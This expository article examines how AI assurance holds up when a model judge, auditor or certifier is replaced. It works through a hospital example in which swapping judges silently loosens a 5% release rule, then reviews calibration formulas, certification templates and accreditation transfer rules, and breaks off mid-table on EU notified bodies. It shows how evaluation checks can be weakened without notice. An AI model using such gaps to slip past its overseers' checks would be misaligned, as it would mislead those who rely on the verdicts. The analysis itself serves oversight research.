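# Keeping AI assurance valid when an evaluator or auditor is replaced

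## What an evaluation chain is and what changes when an evaluator is replaced

An evaluation chain is a sequence of evaluators, each using the verdicts of those before it. An evaluator here is any person, organisation or program whose verdict on an AI system someone else uses. Such chains exist because the people who buy or regulate an AI system can rarely test it themselves. They rely on an auditor, who relies on the developer's test results. The developer often has a language model mark those tests, because people could not read thousands of answers before every release. Anyone later in the chain, or downstream, depends on all the earlier verdicts.

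Suppose a company's assistant answers patients' questions about their medicines. Before each release, the company runs the assistant on 10,000 questions, and a second language model, the model judge, reads every answer and flags the bad ones. The company releases the assistant only if the judge flags at most 5% of the answers. Once a year, an outside audit firm has clinicians check a sample of the judge's verdicts. After the check in March, the firm issues a certificate. A hospital reads the certificate and offers the assistant to its patients, though nobody on its staff has looked at the judge's work.

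### The terms, applied to the example

Most of the terms for the later links in the chain predate language models and come from conformity assessment, the practice of demonstrating that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain its vocabulary. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. An auditor is an evaluator, usually an organisation, that checks a system or another evaluator against stated criteria. Here the audit firm checks the judge and learns about the assistant only through the judge's verdicts.

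A verifier has the narrower task of checking one definite claim, such as whether a proof, a record or a signature is valid. Suppose the company keeps a signed log of the judge's verdicts. A program that tests the signature and recounts the flags is a verifier. It can establish that the judge flagged 445 of 10,000 answers, but not whether those were the right ones to flag. ISO and IEC use "verification" for claims about past events or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use, which is almost all the hospital cares about.

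An assurance claim is a statement that others rely on, together with the evidence and conditions behind it. Suppose the audit firm claims in March that the judge's verdicts match the clinicians' on at least 97% of the sampled answers, and that the company applies its 5% rule to every release. The certificate is the dated document that records these claims for a stated scope. ISO and IEC reserve the word "certification" for third parties, which are independent of the provider and have no interest as users. If the company vouched for its own judge, that would be a declaration, even if it did so through a consultant it controlled. The standard also warns that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees, so a hospital that wants to recover damages needs a contract as well.

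Accreditation, one level higher, is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to audit or certify others. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. An accreditation of the audit firm covers the firm's competence, impartiality and consistency, and contains no finding about this assistant or this judge.

"Assurance" is the loosest of these terms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for all the ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from an audit, which examines outcomes, mostly after deployment. Assurance also examines the processes behind those outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. By this distinction, the hospital has bought an audit, because the firm looked at verdicts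 and did not ask how the company chooses or replaces its judge.

The last term is calibration, which means measuring an evaluator's errors against trusted labels and correcting its results for them. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, did the measuring part in a setting close to the example. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, so that a safe answer would normally admit that something was missing. Four language models answered these conversations, and four model judges marked the saved answers. On a blinded sample of 50, the judges credited appropriate caution in 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the judge, while the stricter of two independent clinicians credited it in 52%. A hospital with only the judges' figures would have thought the models more careful than that clinician did.

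### One assistant, two judges

Suppose the company replaces its judge between March and the next release. Suppose also that 5% of the new release's answers (500 out of 10,000) are truly bad, and that the assistant is the same whichever judge evaluates it.

Suppose 5% of a release's answers are bad. Judge A, which the auditor examined, flags 90% of bad answers and 2% of good ones. It flags 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064, or 6.4%, of all answers, and the release fails. Judge B flags 70% of bad answers and 1% of good ones. It flags 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0445, or 4.45%, of all answers, and the same release passes.

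| Out of 10,000 answers, 500 of them bad | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged | 450 | 350 |
| Bad answers missed | 50 | 150 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 190 | 95 |
| Share flagged | 6.4% | 4.45% |
| Result under the 5% rule | fails | passes |
| Verdicts that are correct | 97.6% | 97.55% |
| Highest true share of bad answers that still passes | 3.4% | 5.8% |

It is tempting to say that judge B got it right. The assistant has exactly 5% bad answers, the limit is 5%, so it ought to pass. But judge B arrives there because its 150 misses outweigh its 95 false alarms, and it would also pass an assistant with 5.7% bad answers. The bottom row of the table shows what the swap does to the rule. A limit of 5% flagged means at most 3.4% truly bad answers when judge A does the reading, and at most 5.8% when judge B does. The company has changed its safety standard without editing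 a word of it. (An analyst who knew both judges' error rates could work back to the true 5% from either figure, which is the correcting half of calibration.)

The auditor's criterion gives no protection either. Judge A is correct on 9,760 answers and judge B on 9,755, so both clear the 97% bar, and a sample of 400 verdicts would contain about ten errors on average under either judge. The judges differ in how many of their errors are missed bad answers and how many are false alarms, but an overall agreement rate counts both kinds together.

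Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe a problem they call evaluator-replacement ambiguity. When a score moves after a change of judge, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the new judge is more capable, biased in a different direction, or weak on a different part of the test. They also point out that the score depends on the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the parser, which is the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's text. A company can therefore change its evaluator while keeping the same model. In their own experiment with debating judges, the code counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often that happened. In the hospital's chain, a parser that treated unreadable verdicts as "not flagged" would lower the flag rate whenever a new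 judge formatted its replies in a way the parser could not read.

### How replacements come about

Substitution means any replacement of one evaluator by another, announced or not. Cases vary widely, mostly in who makes the decision and who is told about it.

In a planned upgrade, the company picks the new judge and the date, so it can prepare. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes the practice as changing only the judge's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while keeping the prompts, the score threshold and the rest of the pipeline the same. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching. The company also decides whether to tell its auditor. The newer judge isn't necessarily better. In one of the three swaps Zhang and Yang studied, it gave 93% of a pool of research proposals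 the same score.

A provider can force a replacement by retiring the model. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1 is the official leaderboard judge of LiveMedBench, a medical benchmark with 2,756 cases and 16,702 grading criteria, according to *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026). Its maintainers therefore have three months to find another judge, unless they can buy the dedicated capacity that OpenAI offers some developers after a shutdown. GPT-4.1 mini, which Afrasyab used to score the baseline answers, will shut down on the same day. A judge can also become unusable for a particular job while its provider still lists it as available. Afrasyab used GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's input filter had rejected every baseline grading request sent to the newer GPT-5.5.

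How much warning a company gets before a model is retired depends on the provider. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page sets a minimum of 60 days. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) coded 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of five model providers and one hosting platform. Google stated no minimum for its stable versions. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the provider gave three months instead of the promised six. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable.

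A change of model under the same name is harder to catch. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, deprecated it on 8 October, and has since routed every request for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that had built its judge on the older model would still get verdicts from the old name, but Gemini 3.8 Flash would be producing them. Google also offers a standing name for its latest Flash model, and it moved that name to a new model in January 2026 and again in May.

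Google did announce these changes in its changelog, which the developer's engineers may have read but the hospital surely did not. Facchini calls this product drift, because the name now refers to a different model, and found that providers disclosed such changes on their websites but not in the model's responses, where an auditor would look. In version drift, Facchini's other category, the model stays the same but the provider changes how the model is served, for instance through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI acknowledges that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can affect outputs. Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. Facchini studied the models that auditors examine, and found that one showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later under the same name,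 but could not confirm the cause from the documents. The company uses a model judge through the same kind of interface and on the same terms, so there is little reason to think the judge is more stable.

The hospital's chain can also lose its audit firm. There is less evidence about this case, and the best guide is the ISO/IEC standards vocabulary. One of its examples of suspension is when the issuing body temporarily stops doing that type of assessment, so a certificate can be suspended even though nothing about the assistant or the judge has changed. The vocabulary defines both suspension and withdrawal as acts of the body that issued the statement. Under those definitions, a new firm can issue its own certificate but cannot suspend its predecessor's.

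A new firm may also bring new clinicians, who may disagree with the previous ones about what counts as a bad answer. The two independent clinicians in Afrasyab's study read the same 50 answers, and one credited appropriate caution in 52% of them, the other in 70%. An audit firm that switched from one clinician to the other would measure a different error rate for the same judge. The bodies that oversee accreditation can also be replaced. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and a notice above IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) refers readers to the site of its successor, the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

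### What the hospital took for granted

Every sentence in the March certificate is still true after the company moves to judge B. The audit firm examined a judge, that judge agreed with clinicians on more than 97% of the sample, and the company still applies its 5% rule. But what the hospital inferred from the certificate is no longer true. Before the change, the hospital was protected, without knowing the figure, against any release with more than 3.4% bad answers. Now the limit is 5.8%. The inference depended on the unwritten condition that the evaluators would stay the same.

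Facchini argues that every audit result depends on such a condition, because the auditor assumes that the name used in the audit will keep referring to the audited system. He calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". In the hospital's case, the condition applies to both the assistant and the judge, and the judge's provider has no dealings with the hospital. New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which is longer than any of the notice periods Facchini collected.

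The auditor could easily limit the certificate to the judge's exact model, prompt and parser. But the company would then lose its certificate whenever the judge was improved, or was retired for reasons outside the company's control. The UK government raises a similar worry about certifying the processes that assurance firms use, describing certification as "a static process" that makes it harder for firms to update their services as best practice evolves. A looser certificate would avoid this but would not solve the hospital's problem.

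There are four main positions on what an assurance should apply to: each evaluator, certified so that one can replace another; the accredited organisation that audits or certifies; the whole chain, reassessed after a change; or a fixed evaluator and its preserved evidence. Their supporters disagree about how much verdicts change when an evaluator is replaced, whether anyone can detect the replacement, and whether separate certificates are enough to assure the whole chain.

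## Certifying each evaluator so that one can replace another

Supporters of the first position want AI evaluators to be certified individually, as thermometers are. When a hospital buys a new thermometer with its own calibration certificate, nobody reassesses the ward. Similarly, each model judge, auditor or verifier would meet a stated standard for its own step, and any other evaluator with a valid certificate for that step could replace it. The hospital in the example would then have no reason to care which judge the company used.

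### The case for interchangeable evaluators

One reason to certify each evaluator separately is that checking one component against a known standard takes less time than auditing the whole chain again. If a company had to bring its audit firm back for the whole chain every time it retired a model, it would be tempted to keep quiet about the change.

There is also a statistical reason to think that certifying each evaluator can work. A judge's catch rate is the share of bad answers it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good answers it flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that both rates are properties of the judge and don't change with the share of bad answers. In a simulation, they held the tested system's accuracy at 50% and varied the share of good answers in the labelled calibration set from 25% to 75%. A correction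 that used only these two rates stayed unbiased throughout, while the three other corrections did not.

If the two rates do travel with the judge, a safety limit can travel too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on truly bad answers into a limit on flags for a particular judge:

flag limit = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true limit

Under judge A, the company's 5% rule kept truly bad answers to 3.4%. Judge B catches 70% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, so the same protection needs a flag limit of 1% + 69% × 3.4%, or about 3.35%. If the company lowered its limit to 3.35% on the day it installed judge B, the hospital would be as safe as before. This is the strongest point in the position's favour. In the example, the rule loosened unnoticed because its limit was stated in flags, and a certificate with judge B's error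 rates would have let the company recalculate that limit.

Certifying the new evaluator may also be inexpensive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that a company can run a new judge on the answers people labelled for the old one, with no new labelling. According to Fiedler, guidance from LangChain and Microsoft already recommends this when a judge changes.

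### What the certificate has to contain

The certificate needs both error rates, because an overall agreement rate hid the difference between judges A and B. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, found the same problem with two real model judges, which it compared with a human who labelled 504 cases without seeing either judge's verdict. One judge, from DeepSeek, agreed with the human on 91.4% of verdicts and the other, Claude Sonnet 5, on 90.0%, so a standard of "at least 90% agreement" would admit both. But DeepSeek's judge tended to reject answers that the human accepted, and Claude tended to accept answers that the human rejected. hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025) advises engineers who build such judges to aim for a high rate of correct verdicts on good and bad cases separately, using labelled cases held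 back from development.

Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers a template for certifying evaluators. It gives machine-checked proofs for the ordinary code that surrounds a language model. Proofs cannot settle whether a model has understood a sentence, so the paper lists five components that the proofs must assume are correct. For each, it gives the claim being assumed, the evidence for it, where it applies and how often someone must re-test it.

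One of the five decides whether a retrieved passage supports a claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The assertion is that it sorts every claim and passage correctly. The evidence is a held-out labelled set from the same field, together with agreement with expert annotators. The scope is limited to documents within the field and passages of a length the model saw in training. The re-test is due every month, and again whenever the document collection or the model changes. For a component that rewords text, the re-test is due every quarter and on any replacement. Another component supplies repeated samples that are supposed to be independent, and that assumption needs checking on every call. Koomullil holds that a deployment without current evidence for every component it relies on is not auditable, even if all its proofs check. (He also gives a theorem for combining certificates across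 a pipeline.)

Applied to the hospital's chain, a certificate for judge B might look like this, with invented but consistent figures.

| Item | Entry for judge B |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag or pass each answer to a patient's question about medicines, under a named set of marking rules |
| Evaluator | Exact model, prompt, settings and parser |
| Inputs covered | Questions in English from adult patients; answers from the assistant's current release |
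| Catch rate | 70% (95% confidence limits: 63% to 76%) |
| False-alarm rate | 1% (95% confidence limits: 0.7% to 1.4%) |
| Labelled evidence | 4,000 answers drawn at random, 200 of them bad; who labelled them and how they settled disagreements |
| Expiry | Three months from the date of the test |
| Void if | The model, prompt or parser changes; the company updates the assistant; patients begin to ask new kinds of question |

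The entry on who labelled the evidence matters because clinicians can disagree as widely as the two in Afrasyab's study did. If two judges were certified against different clinicians, nobody could compare their error rates, and neither judge could safely replace the other.

The last row matters even more. Most people would expect a change to the judge to void its certificate, but far fewer would expect the same of a change to the assistant. The evidence for that entry is the main difficulty with the position.

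### Correcting the flagged rate

As in the sums for judges A and B, the flagged rate is the true rate times the catch rate, plus the remaining share of answers times the false-alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee and colleagues apply to model judges:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

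Judge B flagged 4.45% of the new release. With judge B's own error rates, the formula gives (4.45 − 1) / (70 − 1) = 3.45 / 69, which is 5%, the true figure. If the company's software still uses the error rates from judge A's certificate, 90% and 2%, the formula gives (4.45 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 2.45 / 88, or 2.8%.

The wrong correction does more harm than none, because the raw 4.45% was only about half a point from the true value and the "corrected" 2.8% is more than two points away. The corrected figure is also below the 3.4% that the hospital had unknowingly relied on, so a release that should fail would pass, and the statistical adjustment would seem to justify it.

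Even the right correction fixes only the total. Judge B still misses 150 bad answers, and the formula does not show which ones. If the company uses flags to decide which answers to rewrite, it needs a judge that flags the right ones. Zhang and Yang make a similar distinction for judges that give scores. They recommend recalibrating only if the new judge is uniformly harsher or more lenient. If the judge ranks answers in a different order, they recommend scoring everything again, and if it no longer distinguishes between answers, they recommend withholding it.

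### The cost of the labels

An auditor can measure a catch rate only on answers that are truly bad, and a decent assistant produces few of them. If 5% of answers are bad, clinicians would have to check about 4,000 randomly drawn answers to find 200 bad ones, which would take 200 hours at three minutes an answer.

Having clinicians read only the answers that judge A flagged would save time but bias the sample. About 70% of those answers are bad, so clinicians would find 200 bad ones in fewer than 300 readings, but the sample would contain none that judge A missed. Judge A would appear to catch every bad answer, and judge B's catch rate would be measured only on bad answers that judge A caught.

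Labels also determine how much room for error the company has to leave. Feng and colleagues lower the flag limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge, so that a release at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. Suppose the hospital asks for proof that fewer than 5% of answers are bad, and judge B reads 10,000 of them. Their formula gives these limits:

| Labelled answers behind judge B's certificate | Bad answers among them | Highest flagged rate that passes | True share of bad answers at that rate |
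|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | n/a | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 3.95% | 4.3% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

A company whose evaluator was certified on few labels needs a better assistant to pass the same test. This is a fair way to account for uncertainty about the evaluator, and it gives the company a reason to pay for more labels.

However, the clinicians could have got a more precise estimate without a judge. Judge B's corrected estimate for this release, which relies on 4,000 labels, is 5%, give or take 0.9 points. Labelling 4,000 answers from the release itself would have taken the same effort and given an estimate of 5%, give or take 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real data. They compared seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none beat human labelling alone for the same number of labels,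 though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini did better than human labelling alone.

So the certificate pays for itself only if the company can use it again for the next release, and the one after that.

### Reusing error rates on a different system

Suppose the company keeps judge B and updates only the assistant. The new release makes the same number of mistakes but words them more smoothly, so judge B now catches 50% of the bad answers and flags 3.45% of all answers. The certificate still lists a catch rate of 70%, so the formula estimates that 3.6% of answers are bad when the true rate is 5%.

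*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives the exact size of this error. If only the catch rate has changed, the error is the true rate times the change in the catch rate, divided by the gap between the certified catch rate and false-alarm rate. Here the error is 5% × −20 points / 0.69, or about −1.4 points.

They then tested the effect on a partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). The judge's average error rates were known exactly, so any remaining error came from applying those averages to agents that behave differently. The corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs.

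Their motivating example comes from an earlier analysis of real agents, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes when the record of the agent's steps was short, but 18% to 48% when it was among the longest. They caution that length alone may not explain the drop. A certificate based mostly on short records would be badly wrong for an agent whose records are long.

One response is to certify the judge separately for each kind of input. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, requiring at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 labels, the qualifying combinations covered 21% of an agent's work. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. When people instead labelled a random 12% of the agent's own output, the average error was about 2 points. For the company,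 that would mean clinicians reading 1,200 of the 10,000 answers in every release, which is closer to an ongoing audit than a certificate.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied the decision that companies face most often, whether a new version is better than the old one. Li used 35 public coding agents and 250 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to check whether a proposed fix works. Three model judges assessed the fixes without seeing the test results, and Li compared 20 pairs of successive versions. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected them with error rates from the old version, the error rose to 19.5 points. The exact ratio between the two errors is uncertain because it couldn't be computed in about a quarter of the resampled data sets, but it is hard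 to dispute that the correction increased the error.

Li's algebra shows how correcting for an imperfect judge can make a comparison between versions worse. An imperfect judge makes real differences between versions look smaller, and the correction reverses this by dividing by the gap between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. The division also enlarges any error specific to one version. Successive versions are usually close in quality, so the correction has little shrinkage to reverse and mostly enlarges error.

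Li also found that judges accepted more of the failed fixes when the agent that wrote them was more capable. The pattern held in a follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands. If medical assistants are similar, judge B will tend to accept more wrong answers than its certificate indicates as the assistant improves, because the remaining mistakes will be harder to spot. Rechecking the judge on a fixed set of old labelled answers would not reveal this. Li notes that such a set can show that the judge is stable, but not whether it is right about new outputs.

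Fiedler's case study shows that the resulting mistakes can be statistically significant. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. When the correction used the same judge error rates for both models, it put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points under one judge and 22 points under the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were far worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. Mistral Large's catch rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 38 points for Qwen but only 9 for Gemma 3.

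Fiedler recommends reporting a check on whether the judge's quality differed between models. This would have flagged the biology comparison, but it isn't enough. In maths, the check looked acceptable for both judges and the two models were practically level, yet using the same error rates for both models still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points under one judge and 6 under the other.

Results in *Contract-Explicit Evaluation* (2026) suggest that a new judge can't safely inherit a certificate from similar judges without being tested itself. The study had 17 model judges that had all scored the same 49,938 comparisons between chatbot answers. It used eight of them to set a bound on how often judges' verdicts conflict, then checked the bound on eight others. The bound should have held 90% of the time but held 55% of the time. It assumes that judges err independently, which they don't.

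The position therefore holds, but more narrowly than its supporters would like. The company can replace judge A with judge B without weakening the hospital's protection if it runs judge B on labelled answers from the *current* assistant and resets the flag limit. It cannot rely on a general certificate to install a judge anywhere, or on an existing certificate after an update to the assistant.

### Moving to a new subject

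Changes of subject raise the same problem for judges that report a probability. If a judge gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them should be. Judges are often overconfident, so developers fit a simple curve that converts a judge's raw scores into more accurate probabilities. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a curve fitted on one subject works on another. It covered 1,176 transfers, using 13 judges, mostly small open models, and eight subjects, including school maths, programming and summarising.

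Recalibrating a judge on a few labelled answers from the new subject made its scores worse less often than reusing a curve fitted on the old subject. In the main set of 448 transfers, a common two-parameter curve fitted on the old subject made the scores worse than the judge's raw ones in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a one-parameter curve fitted on only 16 labelled answers from the new subject. The pattern held when a different model wrote the answers (24% against 5%). With only 40 questions per subject, each individual transfer is noisy, but labelling a few answers from the new subject takes little effort.

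### Passing a test is not always an approval

Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test of whether a curve has failed to transfer to a new subject. It uses the accuracy gap between the original subject and the new one, among other things, to calculate the smallest error the curve could have in the new subject. If that minimum exceeds the tolerance, the curve has failed. Otherwise the curve could still be badly wrong, because the test doesn't calculate the largest possible error. In their example, two new subjects show the same accuracy gap, but the curve is perfect in one and wrong by 50 points in the other.

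With the 16 labels available in each subject, the test rejected nothing. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it caught only 13% of the harmful curves. Customers would therefore learn almost nothing from a company's truthful report that its judge had passed the transfer test.

The hospital's audit firm could make the same mistake with judge B. Suppose clinicians read 200 random answers and find ten bad ones, of which judge B caught seven. The firm starts by assuming that judge B is as good as judge A, which catches 90% of bad answers. A judge that good would catch seven or fewer of the ten about 7% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cutoff, so the firm doesn't reject its assumption, and judge B passes. But a judge that catches only 70% of bad answers would pass this test about 65% of the time.

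The firm could instead reverse the burden of proof by assuming that judge B catches at most 80% of bad answers and asking for evidence to the contrary. Catching ten out of ten would not be enough, since a judge with an 80% catch rate would do that about 11% of the time. Judge B would need to catch 14 out of 14, and it would take about 280 random answers to find that many bad ones. Feng and colleagues likewise presume that the system is unsafe until the data show otherwise, so too few labels lead to a refusal. A certificate for a replacement evaluator should state what the test presumed, because an evaluator can be said to have "passed" under either presumption.

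### Trust without labels

Since labels are the main expense, several researchers have looked for ways to do without them. The basic obstacle is that the flagged rate alone is not enough to determine the share of bad answers or the judge's error rates. In the example, judge B flags 4.45% of answers when 5% are bad, but a judge with judge A's error rates would flag the same percentage when 2.8% are bad.

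Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this for probability scores. Without an assumption about how scores relate to correctness in the new subject, every method that lacks labels there will be off by at least 25 points in one of two situations it cannot distinguish. Koomullil conjectures more broadly that no system can prove its own confidence scores calibrated without labelled data from outside. Any method meant to work without labels must therefore rely on an assumption, and evaluators should ask whether that assumption is easier to check than the labels are to collect.

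One method estimates the true rate and the quality of three judges from how the judges agree. If the judges make their mistakes independently, they agree mainly because each tends to be right, so the verdicts of better judges are more strongly correlated. Three judges yield three pairwise measures of agreement and one measure for all three, and these four numbers are enough to solve for both the true rate and each judge's quality. Ameur and colleagues prove this, but they also show that judges that make the same mistakes on the same cases look more accurate than they are. As the judges' errors became more alike in a simulation, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while that of an audit in which people labelled a random 10% stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points. In the public data they cite, judges' errors were strongly correlated, and two of the judges were built on the same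 underlying model. Estimating how alike the errors are takes outside evidence, most naturally human labels. Ameur and colleagues recommend the random audit whenever there is a budget for it.

de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, takes a different approach, borrowed from cryptographic protocols in which one party proves that it knows a secret without revealing it. The evaluator receives a case and a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. It must produce a second case that is similar in the relevant ways, and commit to a label for it. A verifier then picks one of two checks at random. One checks whether the parts of the two cases meet the same criteria, and the other whether the overall results on the rubric match. An evaluator that is bluffing can prepare for either check but not for both. de Wynter proves that it escapes detection with a probability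 of one in four per round, so after three rounds the chance is 1 in 64. The share of cases in which the evaluator survives every round is the measure of trust.

In a test with chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, GPT-4.1 survived the verifier's challenges in 86% to 88% of cases with the rubric it had been tuned for, but in just over 1% with an unfamiliar one. A quick way to detect when a judge can't handle a task would be valuable, but this test has serious gaps as the basis for a certificate. In an experiment with artificial data, a simple decision tree survived every challenge while labelling only 62% of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%. In the West Frisian test, GPT-4.1 was also the verifier, under a different prompt, and de Wynter had chosen the prompts with the help of labelled examples.

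The proof assumes that the rubric fully determines the right label, that there are only two labels, and that the verifier applies the criteria correctly. For medicines, a criterion might be "the answer does not suggest a dangerous dose". A verifier that could check this reliably would already be almost a good judge, and the company would want to see that verifier's error rates.

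## Accrediting the organisations that audit and certify

Even if a judge has been carefully certified, the hospital still depends on whoever certified it, and on their recertifying it after every update to the assistant. Supporters of accreditation want the assurance to rest on the organisation that does this work. They argue that if an audit firm has been found competent by an accreditation body, the hospital can rely on its verdicts whichever clinicians or model judges the firm uses. They add that if the firm closes, another firm accredited for the same work can replace it.

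### The case for interchangeable auditors

Hospitals already rely on accreditation when they send blood samples to outside laboratories. They check that a laboratory is accredited for the test they need, rather than inspecting its machines or interviewing its staff. If the laboratory closes, they send the samples to another accredited one.

A certifier audits and certifies a company, and an accreditation body, such as UKAS, assesses the certifier. Accreditation bodies regularly evaluate one another through teams of peers, and those that pass sign an agreement to recognise each other's work. The IAF, which ran this agreement for certifiers until the end of 2025, considered certificates of the same main type "equally reliable" whichever accredited certifier issued them (IAF, 2023).

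Buyers of AI audits have nothing as dependable. Shea Brown, who founded the audit firm BABL AI, says of clients: "They can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work" (quoted in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI). Large companies call one of a few well-known names instead. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares this with George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount them all. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

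Accreditation also copes with change better than a certificate for a single judge does. An accredited firm can hire new clinicians or rewrite its marking rules without needing a new certificate for each tool, which addresses the UK government's worry that certification freezes methods. The system has also survived a change at the top, when Global Accreditation Cooperation replaced IAF and its counterpart for laboratories, ILAC. According to NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators, existing accredited results keep their recognition without interruption, and certifiers can use the old marks until about January 2029. The letter includes a model clause for regulations and contracts, which requires a certificate from any body whose accreditor has signed the new agreement for the relevant standard and scope. A hospital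 that used this clause would not have to name an audit firm.

The firm's accreditation does not guarantee consistent results when a model judge is replaced. An accredited firm could replace its own model judge and report different results for the same assistant. In the hospital's chain, the company rather than the firm replaced judge A with judge B, and the firm remained just as competent.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

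An audit of the company's AI management system would at least examine how the company replaces judges. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for these systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and records through which an organisation controls its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify them. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditor competence, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

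The general standard already requires that the people who decide on a certificate are not the ones who did the review. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must also have verified that the company has corrected any major failure to meet the standard, and accepted its plans for correcting minor ones.

An auditor working to these standards could ask the company for its procedure for changing judges and for the records of the last change. That would close one gap in the March audit, which covered only verdicts. But the company could follow its documented procedure exactly and still install a judge that misses more bad answers than the old one.

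### Moving a certificate to another certifier

A company may change certifiers because its current one has closed or lost its accreditation, or because it prefers another. IAF's Mandatory Document 2 (MD 2) covers all these cases for management-system certificates. IAF's archive still lists the document, and according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a notice from the US accreditation body ANAB, certifiers continue to work under current requirements until further notice.

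1. The new certifier checks that the certificate is valid and that the old certifier's accreditation came under the mutual recognition agreement. It cannot accept a suspended certificate.
2. It reviews the company's reasons for moving, the last full audit report, the latest surveillance report, unresolved failures, complaints and any dealings with regulators. If the company can't produce the audit reports, it becomes a new client and starts from the beginning.
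3. If the documents raise a concern, such as an unresolved major failure, the new certifier visits the company. MD 2 adds a note that this visit "is not an audit".
4. It verifies corrections of major failures and accepts plans for the minor ones.
5. Staff who did not carry out the review decide whether to issue a certificate. If they do, the company normally keeps its existing audit timetable. The new certificate can show the original certification date, with a note that a different body certified the company until the move.

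When the old certifier has closed or lost its accreditation, the company has six months to complete the transfer, or less if the certificate expires sooner. If the old certifier is still operating and accredited, it must hand over the documents on request and may not suspend or withdraw a client's certificate because the client is leaving. If it does, its accreditation body can take action, up to withdrawing its accreditation.

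So a company can obtain a certificate from a certifier that has never audited it and may not audit it until the next scheduled surveillance visit. The new certifier trusts the old one's audit because both are accredited, which makes them interchangeable in practice. The hospital's March certificate could not be transferred this way because it concerned a judge's verdicts, and MD 2 covers only management systems.

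### When an EU assessor stops or loses its status

EU law gives an assessor's successor less credit. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess high-risk AI systems. Article 36 sets out what happens to a notified body's certificates in three situations.

| What happens to the notified body | What keeps its certificates valid | For how long |
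|---|---|---|
| It stops work by choice | Another notified body confirms in writing that it will take responsibility for the systems | Up to nine months; the new body must finish a full assessment by then |
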